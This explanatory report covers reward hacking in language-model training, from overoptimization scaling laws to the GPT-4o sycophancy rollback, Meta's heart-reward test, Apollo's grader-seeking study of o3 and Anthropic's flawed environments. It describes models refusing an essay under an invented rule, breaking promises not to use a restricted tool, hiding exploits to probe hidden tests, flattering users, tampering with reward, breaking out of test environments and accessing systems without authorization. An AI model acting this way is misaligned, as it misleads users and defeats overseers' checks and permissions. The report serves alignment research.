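In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) trace such errors to compression. A reward model reduces everything people care about to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument can get the same score, and tuning then favors whichever is easier to produce.

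*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats overoptimization as a kind of distribution shift in the policy's answers rather than in the prompts. According to its analysis, standard RLHF may not reach the best policy even with unlimited training data, because all of that data compares answers from the untuned model. Labeling the policy's current answers addresses this more directly but brings the problems of repeated retraining.

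### Length bias in real reward models

Real preference data favors longer answers, which won about 60% of pairs in the training data that *RRM* (2024) examines. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) found in three settings that most of the reward increase during RLHF came from longer answers. A reward based only on length reproduced most of the improvement over supervised fine-tuning. So either the evaluators mostly wanted longer answers, or the evaluation shared the reward model's bias.

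Newer reward models can have the opposite bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested whether reward models could pick the correct solution to grade-school math problems. An older model, DeBERTa, picked it 84% of the time when it was verbose but only 50% of the time when it was concise. All four newer models did better when the correct solution was concise. AllenAI's Llama-8B scored 81% on concise solutions and 56% on verbose ones. Removing the length signal raised its score on verbose solutions to 76% and barely changed its score on concise ones. Without that signal, DeBERTa scored about 46% on both, no better than guessing.

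Correcting for length can also push the policy toward a different flaw. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with and without a length penalty. The strongest penalty cut the average answer from 204 to 170 tokens, but the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84 and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell from 56% to 41%. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, stated confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed at the untuned model's level, so the penalty caused both changes. A likely reason is that hedging takes words, so a length penalty discourages it.

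Lamparth and colleagues also proved that no score computed on a fixed set of old answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from one that only moves the bias elsewhere, even if the true reward of every answer is known. To distinguish the two, developers have to test the newly tuned policy's own answers and track several traits at once. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published methods and found that none had been reported with enough evidence to make this distinction.

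### Measuring the decline with a gold model

Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI traced the decline using a 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as the gold standard. Using human judges would have been expensive, because each point on the curve needs many new comparisons. The gold-standard model scored 100,000 pairs of answers, and the higher-scoring answer in each pair was always labeled as better, so the labels contained no random noise. The researchers trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on these labels. They then optimized a language model, usually one with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy and tracked its scores from both the proxy and the gold standard.

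They optimized with reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's weights, and with best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The KL divergence of best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, using the natural logarithm, so best-of-1,000 has a KL of 5.9 and best-of-60,000 has a KL of 10.

One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. Of 100, it was a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. Of 30,000, it was a description of a pothole, with a gold score of 0.55. The gold model therefore mistakenly rated a pothole above the expected answer, and the experiment has no way to correct this because it uses gold scores as the ground truth.

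Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed simple curves. If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gains are

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

Here α sets how fast the gain grows at first, and β sets how strongly overoptimization reduces it. Both are fitted to the results, and this β is not the coefficient of the KL penalty. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its predictions held up when they tested it up to n = 60,000. This is better evidence than a good fit to data they had already seen. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to zero, where its slope is infinite.

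### Where the gain peaks and where it is gone

The gain peaks where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). The gain returns to zero at d = α/β, which is twice the distance and four times the KL of the peak.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d. Setting this to zero gives the peak, and setting α − β log d to zero gives the point where the gain is gone:

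peak: d = e^(α/β − 1), with a gain of βd

gain gone: d = e^(α/β)

So the gain falls to zero at e times the distance at which it peaks, or about 7.4 times the KL at the peak. With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.4, the gain peaks at a KL of about 20 and falls to zero at about 148.

| KL divergence | Gain |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 1.71 |
| 20 | 1.79 |
| 40 | 1.66 |
| 80 | 1.11 |
| 148 | 0.00 |
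| 200 | −0.84 |

The top of this curve is fairly flat. Stopping at half the ideal KL loses about 5% of the peak gain, and going to twice the ideal loses about 7.5%. A team that isn't sure where the peak lies therefore loses little by stopping somewhat early. The proxy score won't help locate the peak, because it rises both before and after it.

Larger reward models had a smaller β in the reinforcement learning runs, while α stayed almost the same. Even a small drop in β, from 0.4 to 0.3, would move the peak from a KL of 20 to 106 and raise the peak gain from 1.79 to 3.09.

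More preference data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size were barely better than guessing. The extra comparisons had to be new. Four passes over the same 2,000 made almost no difference, while one pass over 8,000 different comparisons clearly improved the reward model.

A larger policy gained less from tuning because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The training method mattered more than policy size. Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n to reach the same gain, so a safe KL for one method can't be used to set a limit for the other.

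### Newer models, same problem

Four years later, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) repeated the design with newer models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that reasons before it scores an answer. They trained smaller judges, with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, on its scores, and then trained three language models against those judges for up to 1,200 steps. Every language model trained with a judge that didn't reason ended in severe reward hacking. Most reached the maximum score of 9 from their own judge while their score from the gold judge fell. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed the decline, but didn't prevent it.

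Training against judges that had learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning kept raising the gold score, but the answers were useless. When a user asked for 350 words on habits for success, one policy refused, citing an invented platform rule against writing essays, and added a note approving its own refusal. This policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark that used a different judge, GPT-4.1. A rising gold score is therefore weak evidence that answers are improving when the gold judge is a model.

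Tests on fixed answers didn't predict which judges would fail. A 4-billion-parameter judge trained on the gold judge's reasoning and an 8-billion-parameter judge trained without it agreed with the gold judge almost equally well (85.9 and 86.0 out of 100). But only the policies trained with the smaller judge achieved high gold scores.

Rubrics have the same weakness. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy was trained on medical rubrics and tested on a separate, difficult health benchmark. Its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240. By step 600 the gold score had fallen, while the proxy score had risen to 72%. A run on science questions dropped 22 points from its peak.

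An imperfect reward produces this curve only when its errors favor the behavior that tuning encourages. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) explains that a reward model that adds the same constant to every score still ranks all answers correctly, so optimizing against it does no harm.

*Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) reports a run with no visible reward hacking. Over 100 training steps and 25,600 samples, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy. This was easy to check because the questions had an answer key, but 100 steps is not very long. The medical policy in *Rubric Dropout* was also still improving at step 100, although the amount of training per step can differ between experiments.

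### DPO also overoptimizes

DPO has the same problem, even though it doesn't use a separate reward model. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found much the same rise and fall in quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They tuned Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They tried seven penalty strengths for each and had GPT-4 judge the summaries.

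Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. With weak KL penalties, the models did best after training on only a quarter of the data, and training on the rest made them worse. The smallest model deteriorated almost immediately, while the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO. The formula d(α − β log d) fitted the win rates with about half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well as the formula, so the exact shape of the curve is uncertain.

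With DPO, answers can get worse for a different reason than in ordinary RLHF. DPO's loss compares only the two answers in each pair and doesn't directly limit the probability of other answers. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C. One annotator prefers A to B, another prefers B to A, and nobody rates C. The loss is lowest when the policy favors A and B equally. Giving each of them half the probability achieves this, but so does giving C nearly all of it and splitting the rest equally between A and B. In a small simulated task with only one preference pair, Rafailov and colleagues found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability onto answers outside the data.

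Overoptimization is hard to detect from the usual training statistics. For DPO and SLiC, how accurately a policy's implied rewards predicted preferences had little or no relation to its win rate. Correcting for length didn't stop the overoptimization and may have made it worse.

### How much gain can the data support?

Leo Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the curve depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model. It has a large pool of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Each answer has a probability p of being relevant to a given prompt. The developer has M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and the policy can move at most a KL of K from the reference model. The gain can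 then be no larger than

σ √( 2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)} )

The proof limits the gain in two separate ways, and the smaller limit applies.

The reference policy selects answers without knowing their rewards, so its average gain is zero. By a standard inequality from information theory, a policy within a KL of K of the reference can raise that average by at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. The bound is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This explains why gains in earlier experiments at first grew roughly with the square root of the KL.

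The number of comparisons limits how much the policy can gain from the data. M comparisons include at most 2M different answers, of which at most 2pM, on average, are relevant to a given prompt. The data contains no information about other answers, so choosing one of them gains nothing on average. At best, the policy picks the highest of about 2pM random draws, and the expected maximum of N draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 log N). The added 1 in the formula accounts for the option of choosing an average answer instead.

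The maximum of many random draws grows very slowly with their number. With M = 300,000 comparisons and an assumed p of 0.001, about 600 labeled answers are relevant to each prompt, and the data limits the gain to 3.58σ. Ten times as many comparisons would raise that limit by about 17%, to 4.17σ, and another tenfold increase would add only 12%. The original dataset supports a KL of about 6.4, and the tenfold larger one supports 8.7. Moving the policy beyond the KL its dataset supports can't raise the limit, and it gives the policy more room to exploit errors.

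An upper bound may not be achievable. Aouad and colleagues also prove that a suitable set of comparisons can get within a constant factor of a similar formula, but only if p√(2M) is at least 4. With p = 0.001, this would take at least 8 million comparisons. Their bound levels off instead of falling because it describes the best possible use of the data, and a real reward model can do much worse.

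They tested the predicted effect of M with Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward, a 70-billion-parameter reward model, as the gold standard. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model answered 1,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, and the gold model compared 300 pairs of answers per prompt. They trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then applied best-of-n to 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold gain for each proxy.

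For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 99.0% for log M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The difference between √(log M) and log M wasn't significant, though √(log M) fit better for the larger proxies, which were trained on clean labels. Each fit used only ten trained models, so the evidence for sharply diminishing returns is stronger than the evidence for one exact formula. The researchers also increased M by adding prompts, from two to 1,000, so part of the improvement may have come from more varied prompts.

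A repeat of the experiment used noisy labels for the two smaller proxies. Random errors changed 33.6% of the gold model's choices, most often when two answers had similar scores. That rate is within the range of published estimates for real annotators. Peak gains still grew slowly with M, and √(log M) explained about 95 to 96% of the variation. In the theory, too, random noise leaves the upper bound unchanged but reduces the gain that the proof can guarantee. Neither the theory nor the experiment covers errors that annotators share.

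None of these experiments trained a policy. Besides best-of-n, Aouad and colleagues reweighted the reference model's answers by their scores, which approximates ideal training with a KL penalty. Both methods only choose among answers the reference model already writes, so a trained policy could drift further toward answers the reward model misjudges.

### When do KL limits help?

A KL penalty works when it stops the policy before errors outweigh improvements. In Leo Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty had the same effect as ending training early. The gold score depended on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, and the penalty didn't raise the score at any given distance. They warn that this result may be sensitive to training settings. Liu and colleagues found that a KL penalty didn't prevent reward hacking in their experiments.

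The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves, but not in which direction. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows that if the reference model rarely hacks and the policy stays close enough to it, the policy will rarely hack either. But the penalty doesn't depend on which answers are correct, so it discourages useful changes as well as harmful ones. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proposes suppressing only the updates for which the reward model is unreliable. On a 1-billion-parameter policy, this method reached a higher peak gold score than any KL penalty tested.

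A low logged KL may not guarantee that a model's accuracy stays close to the reference model's. In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a legal reasoning model's accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between training steps 15 and 45, while the logged KL stayed below 0.01. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL of 0.007 over whole answers would keep average accuracy within 6 percentage points of the reference model's. The logged figure is probably a smaller quantity, such as the average KL per token, which would add up over a long answer. With only 84 questions, chance may also explain part of the drop, but the damage by the end of training was real, with accuracy down 43 points on 320 questions. A team that relies on a KL limit should check which KL its software reports.

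Even a true KL limit can fail if a few answers have enormous reward errors. Suppose one answer in a billion is worthless but has a reward error of 10,000. A policy that gives this answer 1% of the time and otherwise behaves like the reference model raises its average reward by about 100, with a KL of only 0.15. If errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a one-in-a-billion error would be about 6, and the same change would raise the average reward by only 0.06.

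Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when extreme reward errors are common enough (a "heavy-tailed" distribution), some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the reference model, even with a KL penalty. Weakening the penalty allows the best policy to become arbitrarily useful if extreme errors are rare enough, as they appeared to be in the reward models the paper measured. But gold scores still fell in the experiments above, so the rarity of extreme errors alone doesn't make a weak penalty safe.

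A strong KL penalty can also preserve the reference model's faults. In one setting in *Wrong the Same Way* (2026), training without a strong penalty reduced hacking, and strengthening the penalty lowered accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1% because it pulled the policy back toward the reference model's mix of good and bad answers. Some recent large training runs use no KL penalty, including successful ones with rule-based rewards for reasoning. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) cites them in arguing for better rewards, with KL limits as a last resort. That makes sense when a program can check the answers, but better rewards are harder to build for matters of taste.

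### These curves measure training, not time

All of these curves show change with training effort or selection strength, not with time in service. If a developer stopped at a KL of 80, the gain at launch was 1.11, according to the earlier table. It will be the same a year later, as long as requests and users' standards don't change.

Users may get a smaller gain than the launch figure suggested if the developer measured it with the reward model. The actual gain can also fall if an update trains the policy further against the same reward model or, without any retraining, if an operator using best-of-n sampling increases n.

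## Has reward hacking undone alignment in deployed products?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered and agreed with users so readily that the company withdrew it within days. This is the clearest public case of reward hacking in a deployed product. Meta saw a milder case in a live test of its own chatbot. Both companies had trained on their users' reactions. The best-documented cases from 2026 involve scores on coding and other tasks rather than user reactions, and developers found them in training or tests. None of the companies published a comparison with the untuned reference model, so outsiders can't tell how much of the original alignment gain reward hacking erased.

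### How one update made ChatGPT sycophantic

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of the GPT-4o update. The company had released five major updates to the model in under a year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. For each update, OpenAI uses supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with several reward signals at once. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's written rules for model behavior, and whether users like it. Teams test many small changes separately, then combine them into one candidate for launch.

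The April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One of them added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings sometimes favor agreeable answers, which probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though OpenAI had no evidence that it does so broadly.

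Harmless-looking changes can add up this way because tuning exaggerates small differences in reward. As an invented example, suppose the reference model gives a frank answer and a flattering one equally often, and the frank answer earns 0.30 more reward. With a penalty coefficient β of 0.1, the best policy flatters 5% of the time. A change that shifts the reward difference by 0.12 toward flattery raises this to 14%, which a reviewer might accept. Three such changes raise it to 65%. OpenAI hasn't published its reward weights, so this only shows that its explanation is plausible.

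OpenAI doesn't call the episode reward hacking, but it fits the definition. The company meant the ratings to measure whether an answer had served the user, and the model earned high ratings partly by pleasing people. The new reward was based on human preferences, and the resulting model reached ordinary users.

### Why the tests looked good

OpenAI checked the candidate with automated tests, safety evaluations, hands-on use by its own experts and an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new model and compared their reactions with everyone else's. The automated tests generally looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI required before a launch tracked sycophancy. The safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users.

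In the A/B test, people seemed to like the new model. But such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other things, and the update had added the same kind of feedback to training. A model that has learned to get good ratings should score well on them, so the result was weak evidence that users were better off. The side-by-side preferences and usage patterns that OpenAI also looks at can share this bias.

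The main warning came from expert testers, some of whom said the model's behavior felt slightly off, although they were more concerned about tone and style than sycophancy. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the favorable numbers, and it launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout ran from Thursday, April 24, to Friday, April 25. OpenAI watched usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night the company changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation) to limit the harm quickly. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

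The problem appeared over one weekend and OpenAI could remove it by restoring the old weights, so a change in users' tastes or requests can't explain it. In the gain formula, only the policy πₜ changed. We don't know how far the gain fell, because OpenAI gave no measurements of sycophancy before or after the update.

It is less clear why a model that did well in the A/B test looked so bad a few days later. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the week of the rollback, attributes this to too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Users may tire of flattery or padding only after many answers. Averages can also hide rare harm. If the new model dangerously encouraged one user in 10,000, the average rating would barely change, but 50,000 of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users would be affected. Besides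 compliments, OpenAI described the model validating doubts, fueling anger and urging impulsive actions.

### How approval becomes a reward for agreement

People who ask a question often don't know the answer, and they can tell whether a reply is friendly much more easily than whether it is true. Tuning can amplify even a slight preference for agreement. If annotators choose an agreeable wrong answer over a disagreeable correct one 55% of the time, a policy tuned with β = 0.1 from a reference model that gave each answer half the time will give the wrong one 88% of the time.

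Thumbs ratings carry less information than comparisons. The user sees only one answer and usually rates it before acting on the advice. Most people don't rate answers.

OpenAI said that user feedback can favor agreeable answers, but didn't say by how much. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports numbers for a related signal at Meta, where the researchers worked. Meta's chatbot lets users press on an answer and leave a heart, called a Love Reaction. About one answer in 1,000 gets one. The researchers trained a reward model, P[Love], on a million examples, a tenth of which had received a heart, to predict how likely an answer is to get one.

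They chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them were more likely to stay. A new user whose share of hearted answers on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. For thumbs-up ratings, the odds were 5% higher. This correlation doesn't prove that earning more hearts would keep more people, because someone who already likes the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back.

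P[Love] predicted hearts well. Its average score on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts during live tests, across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But it was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals because people rarely leave a heart when the chatbot turns them down. Filtering the training data with a safety classifier barely helped.

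In the gold-model experiments on overoptimization, the reward model fails to predict the standard it learned from. P[Love] predicted hearts well, but hearts measure only part of what people want from an answer. A larger reward model or more hearts to train on would improve the predictions without making hearts a better measure of truth.

### Meta's live test

Han and colleagues then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model using P[Love] combined with rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3), both learned from expert annotators. They randomly assigned users to three versions that differed only in the weight on P[Love]. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

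| Weight on hearts | Hearts per 100,000 answers | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | none | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | 110 | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | 128 | −16% | 2.8% |

The 28% gain therefore means 28 more hearts per 100,000 answers. The smaller gain, 9.7%, is much easier to attribute to chance than the 28% gain. Han and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for it runs from about 0.7% to 19%, but it treats every prompt as independent. Since they randomized users, and one user can send many prompts, the true interval is probably wider and may include zero.

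Their abstract omits the loss of helpfulness, and they write in the introduction that the increase of up to 28% came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". However, the version with the 28% gain scored 16% lower on helpfulness than the baseline. Percentage changes in a reward score are hard to interpret because these scores have no natural zero, but the drop was four times as large as the moderate version's. Safety scores fell by similar amounts in both versions.

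The most visible hack was that the heavily weighted model learned to say goodbye in conversations that weren't over. People often leave a heart at the end of a conversation, and answers containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data. When one user typed gibberish several times in a row, the model said goodbye after every message. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

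Han and colleagues saw no reward hacking in the moderate version because it didn't repeat its goodbyes. But about 60% of the total rise in "bye" had already happened at that weight. The habit seems to have grown gradually, and people noticed it only once it became absurd.

The goodbyes can't explain much of the gain in hearts, though. If answers containing "bye" are twice as likely to get a heart, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would increase hearts by only about 2%, compared with the observed 28%. Most of the rest probably came from tone. Answers became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks, and hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Answer length hardly changed, so the familiar bias toward longer answers wasn't the cause.

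Whether a more cheerful chatbot is an improvement depends on what people wanted from it, and for companionship it may well be. The live test measured hearts, but a longer test of whether people kept using the chatbot would have been more informative. As with GPT-4o, the reward came from human preferences and the behavior reached users, but this was a deliberate experiment. The researchers limited the problem by trying several weights, and they suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness.

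### Does training on tasks wear away preference tuning?

Training a 2026 model on automatically graded tasks could damage earlier preference tuning. If the grades don't measure tone or honesty, training could change them as a side effect. A flawed task could also directly reward something that preference tuning had discouraged, such as hiding a failure.

A direct test would start with a preference-tuned model, train it on tasks, and repeat the original human comparisons at several points during that training. The studies described here didn't do this. Anthropic ran an experiment in which its AI agents developed ways to reduce alignment failures, but it listed as a limitation that it hadn't tested whether the improvements would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

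The closest evidence comes from *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). Researchers at Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, and OpenAI studied versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of one training run, which focused on capabilities and included no safety training. They asked whether the model's behavior depended increasingly on what it had learned about the grader, the automated process that scores its work.

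The researchers fine-tuned one copy of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as style guides and meeting transcripts, which described the grader as preferring one coding style and users as preferring another. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. Telling the model directly what the grader likes wouldn't settle the question, because it might recognize the statement as a test. To take an invented example, if the first copy uses the grader's supposed style 70% of the time and the second copy uses that same style 20% of the time, the model has a gap of 50 points in favor of the grader.

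The two parties need to disagree because in early trials, when the documents gave only one party's preferences, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. The researchers checked the final method on models they had trained to please either graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified each model's target.

Across 14 coding tests, later versions of o3 sided more with the grader over users and over OpenAI's leadership, though the trend varied in strength between tests. When the documents set users against the leadership instead, the gap between how often the model sided with each changed comparatively little. So the training seems to have increased the influence of graders in particular, not just the model's readiness to follow any authority.

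Coding style is harmless, but the researchers found a similar pattern with honesty. In one test, the model promises a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but the task then turns out to be impossible without it.

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise when documents said the grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
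| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In these figures, beliefs about the grader affected the late version's honesty more than the early version's. The late version could be more honest than the early one or much less honest, depending on what it had learned about the reward. The figures don't show that task training made the model break more promises. Before it saw any invented documents, the late version already broke the promise at a rate near 87%, and the early version's rate was also well above 40%. The documents probably drew attention to honesty.

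The change was less clear in the models' written reasoning. On tests designed to bring out reward-seeking, both versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32% of transcripts.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account by the same team, includes results for models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had trained to hack their rewards. This training raised the average gap on one coding style from 33 to 86 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. A version of Kimi K2.5 that had learned hacking less thoroughly changed far less. This suggests that learning to hack can make a model more responsive to graders beyond the particular tricks it has learned.

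The reward in the o3 run came from task scores, and the behavior appeared in unreleased versions that had no safety training. We therefore can't tell from the study how much of the behavior preference tuning would have prevented, or how well preference tuning would have held up. Still, the study raises a problem for measuring gains at launch. If a model behaves honestly mainly when it expects honesty to score well, a test it can recognize will overstate how honestly it behaves in use.

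### Why a habit of pleasing graders might spread

A habit that works on every kind of task earns extra reward more often than a trick that works on only one.

For example, suppose a trick adds 0.5 to the reward on one kind of task, while a general habit of working out what the grader rewards adds 0.05 on every kind. If training is split equally between two kinds of task, the trick adds 0.25 to the average reward, five times as much as the habit. If the same amount of training is split equally among 100 kinds, the trick adds only 0.005, a tenth as much as the habit, so training favors the habit instead.

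Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces trait selection decomposition, a formal framework that quantifies which parts of training make a trait more common. They report testing it on several reinforcement learning setups. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

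Similarly, in a toy model from the blog post *Physics of RL*, training on sufficiently varied tasks can make reasoning about reward dominant even if it is rare at first. The rarer it is at the start, the more variety is needed, and this minimum follows a roughly straight line on a log-log plot. A toy model can show that the mechanism is possible, but it can't establish how varied real training would have to be.

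More varied training is the usual way to prevent narrow tricks, because a model that has learned to delete one kind of failing test will do badly on tasks where that doesn't help. But a model that has learned to work out what each grader checks may do well on all of them. Højmark and colleagues similarly point out that the reward can't separate a reward-seeking model from a well-aligned one if both produce the same answers on the training data.

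Reinforcement learning can also spread good traits. In a separate experiment, OpenAI mixed a small amount of training on beneficial traits into a realistic post-training run. The model became more truthful and open to correction, and it did better on dozens of other evaluations, including tests of reward hacking and deception. The improvements persisted when researchers tried to steer the model toward harm. So more reinforcement learning doesn't have to erode alignment. But the beneficial examples were part of the same training mixture, so the result doesn't show what would happen if a later round left them out.

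### Flawed tasks in Anthropic's training

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 31, 2026) describes reward hacking in the training of the company's own models. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that never mentioned a reviewer. It seems to have learned to do this on tasks whose instructions did mention one.

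The same model had also learned to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty by piling on disclaimers and caveats. Even a reward designed to improve alignment can therefore teach a habit that only looks like the desired behavior. Anthropic caught both behaviors during training, went back to a version of the model from before it had learned them, and changed the training environments (the tasks and their graders) before continuing. Anthropic doesn't say whether human preferences contributed to the honesty reward.

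By the spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It also found that some runs had accidentally trained on the model's written reasoning, which it tries to avoid because this could teach a model to hide its real reasoning. In April it froze all changes to its production environments for about a month and rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and incorrect settings. This figure doesn't measure reward hacking alone, and a broken task may teach a model nothing harmful. Anthropic fixed the flagged environments before using them again, but it admits that other flawed environments got through. In some cases, human reviewers had dismissed correct warnings from the automated monitors as false alarms.

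To see what such flaws can do, Anthropic deliberately trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that earlier models had hacked or that reviewers had found to be hackable. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its test environment, attacked other computer systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on making biological weapons. Neither the model from before this training nor several of Anthropic's public models did these things to the same degree.

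The before-and-after comparison is good evidence that the training caused the change. But Anthropic picked those 80 environments because they were hackable, so the experiment shows the effect of concentrated exposure. It doesn't measure how much harm a few flawed environments do in a much larger, mostly sound mixture. Anthropic believes its work on finding and fixing flawed environments is a major reason its released models behave better.

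On July 30, Anthropic reported three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. An outside tester's environment was connected to the internet by mistake, and Anthropic had intentionally turned off the models' usual cyber safeguards for the tests. The models weren't talking with ordinary users, but their actions affected people outside the tests. Anthropic suspects that flaws in its training environments were partly responsible but says they weren't the only cause. OpenAI had its own incidents with agents that summer and also named its reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem, according to Fortune (2026).

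Some task hacking persists in models that the public can use. Højmark and colleagues cite a pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol by the AI evaluator METR. The model hid exploits in its trial submissions to learn about a task's hidden tests. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same setup. The evaluation doesn't show how often the model cheats on ordinary users' work, where there may be no hidden tests to find.

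Anthropic's pre-release checks fell short, much as OpenAI's had the year before. In a follow-up to its August post, Anthropic said its audits hadn't detected misalignment as severe as the July incidents revealed. It has since added tests for that behavior, including a security challenge with no permitted solution, but it expects reward hacking to become harder to reduce as models advance.

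## How fast do users' requests change, and how much does that hurt a tuned model?

People now use ChatGPT for noticeably different things than two years ago, but the change in topics alone would probably lower a frozen model's win rate by only a few points. One large study reports much bigger losses, averaging 73%, but that figure combines a small effect of time with a very large, partly unexplained effect of which users or regions the training data came from.

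### Two ways to lose the same five points

Suppose a tuned model beats its reference model in 70% of comparisons on familiar requests and in 52% on new kinds of requests that its training data barely covered. The table shows two ways its overall win rate could fall after launch (the numbers are invented).

| | Share of new kinds | Win rate on familiar kinds | Win rate on new kinds | Overall win rate |
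|---|---|---|---|---|
| At launch | 10% | 70% | 52% | 68.2% |
| After the mix changes | 40% | 70% | 52% | 62.8% |
| After preferences drift | 10% | 64% | 52% | 62.8% |

When only the mix of requests changes, the average win rate falls by the share of traffic that moved times the difference in win rates, which is 0.30 × 18 = 5.4 points. A win rate of 50% would mean that tuning had added nothing, so the model's lead has fallen from 18.2 points above 50% to 12.8, a loss of about 30%.

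Preference drift can lower the overall win rate by the same amount as a change in the mix of prompts. A developer could tell the two cases apart by asking current users to judge answers to a saved batch of launch-day prompts. The model would still win 68.2% of those comparisons if only the mix had changed, but 62.8% if preferences had drifted instead.

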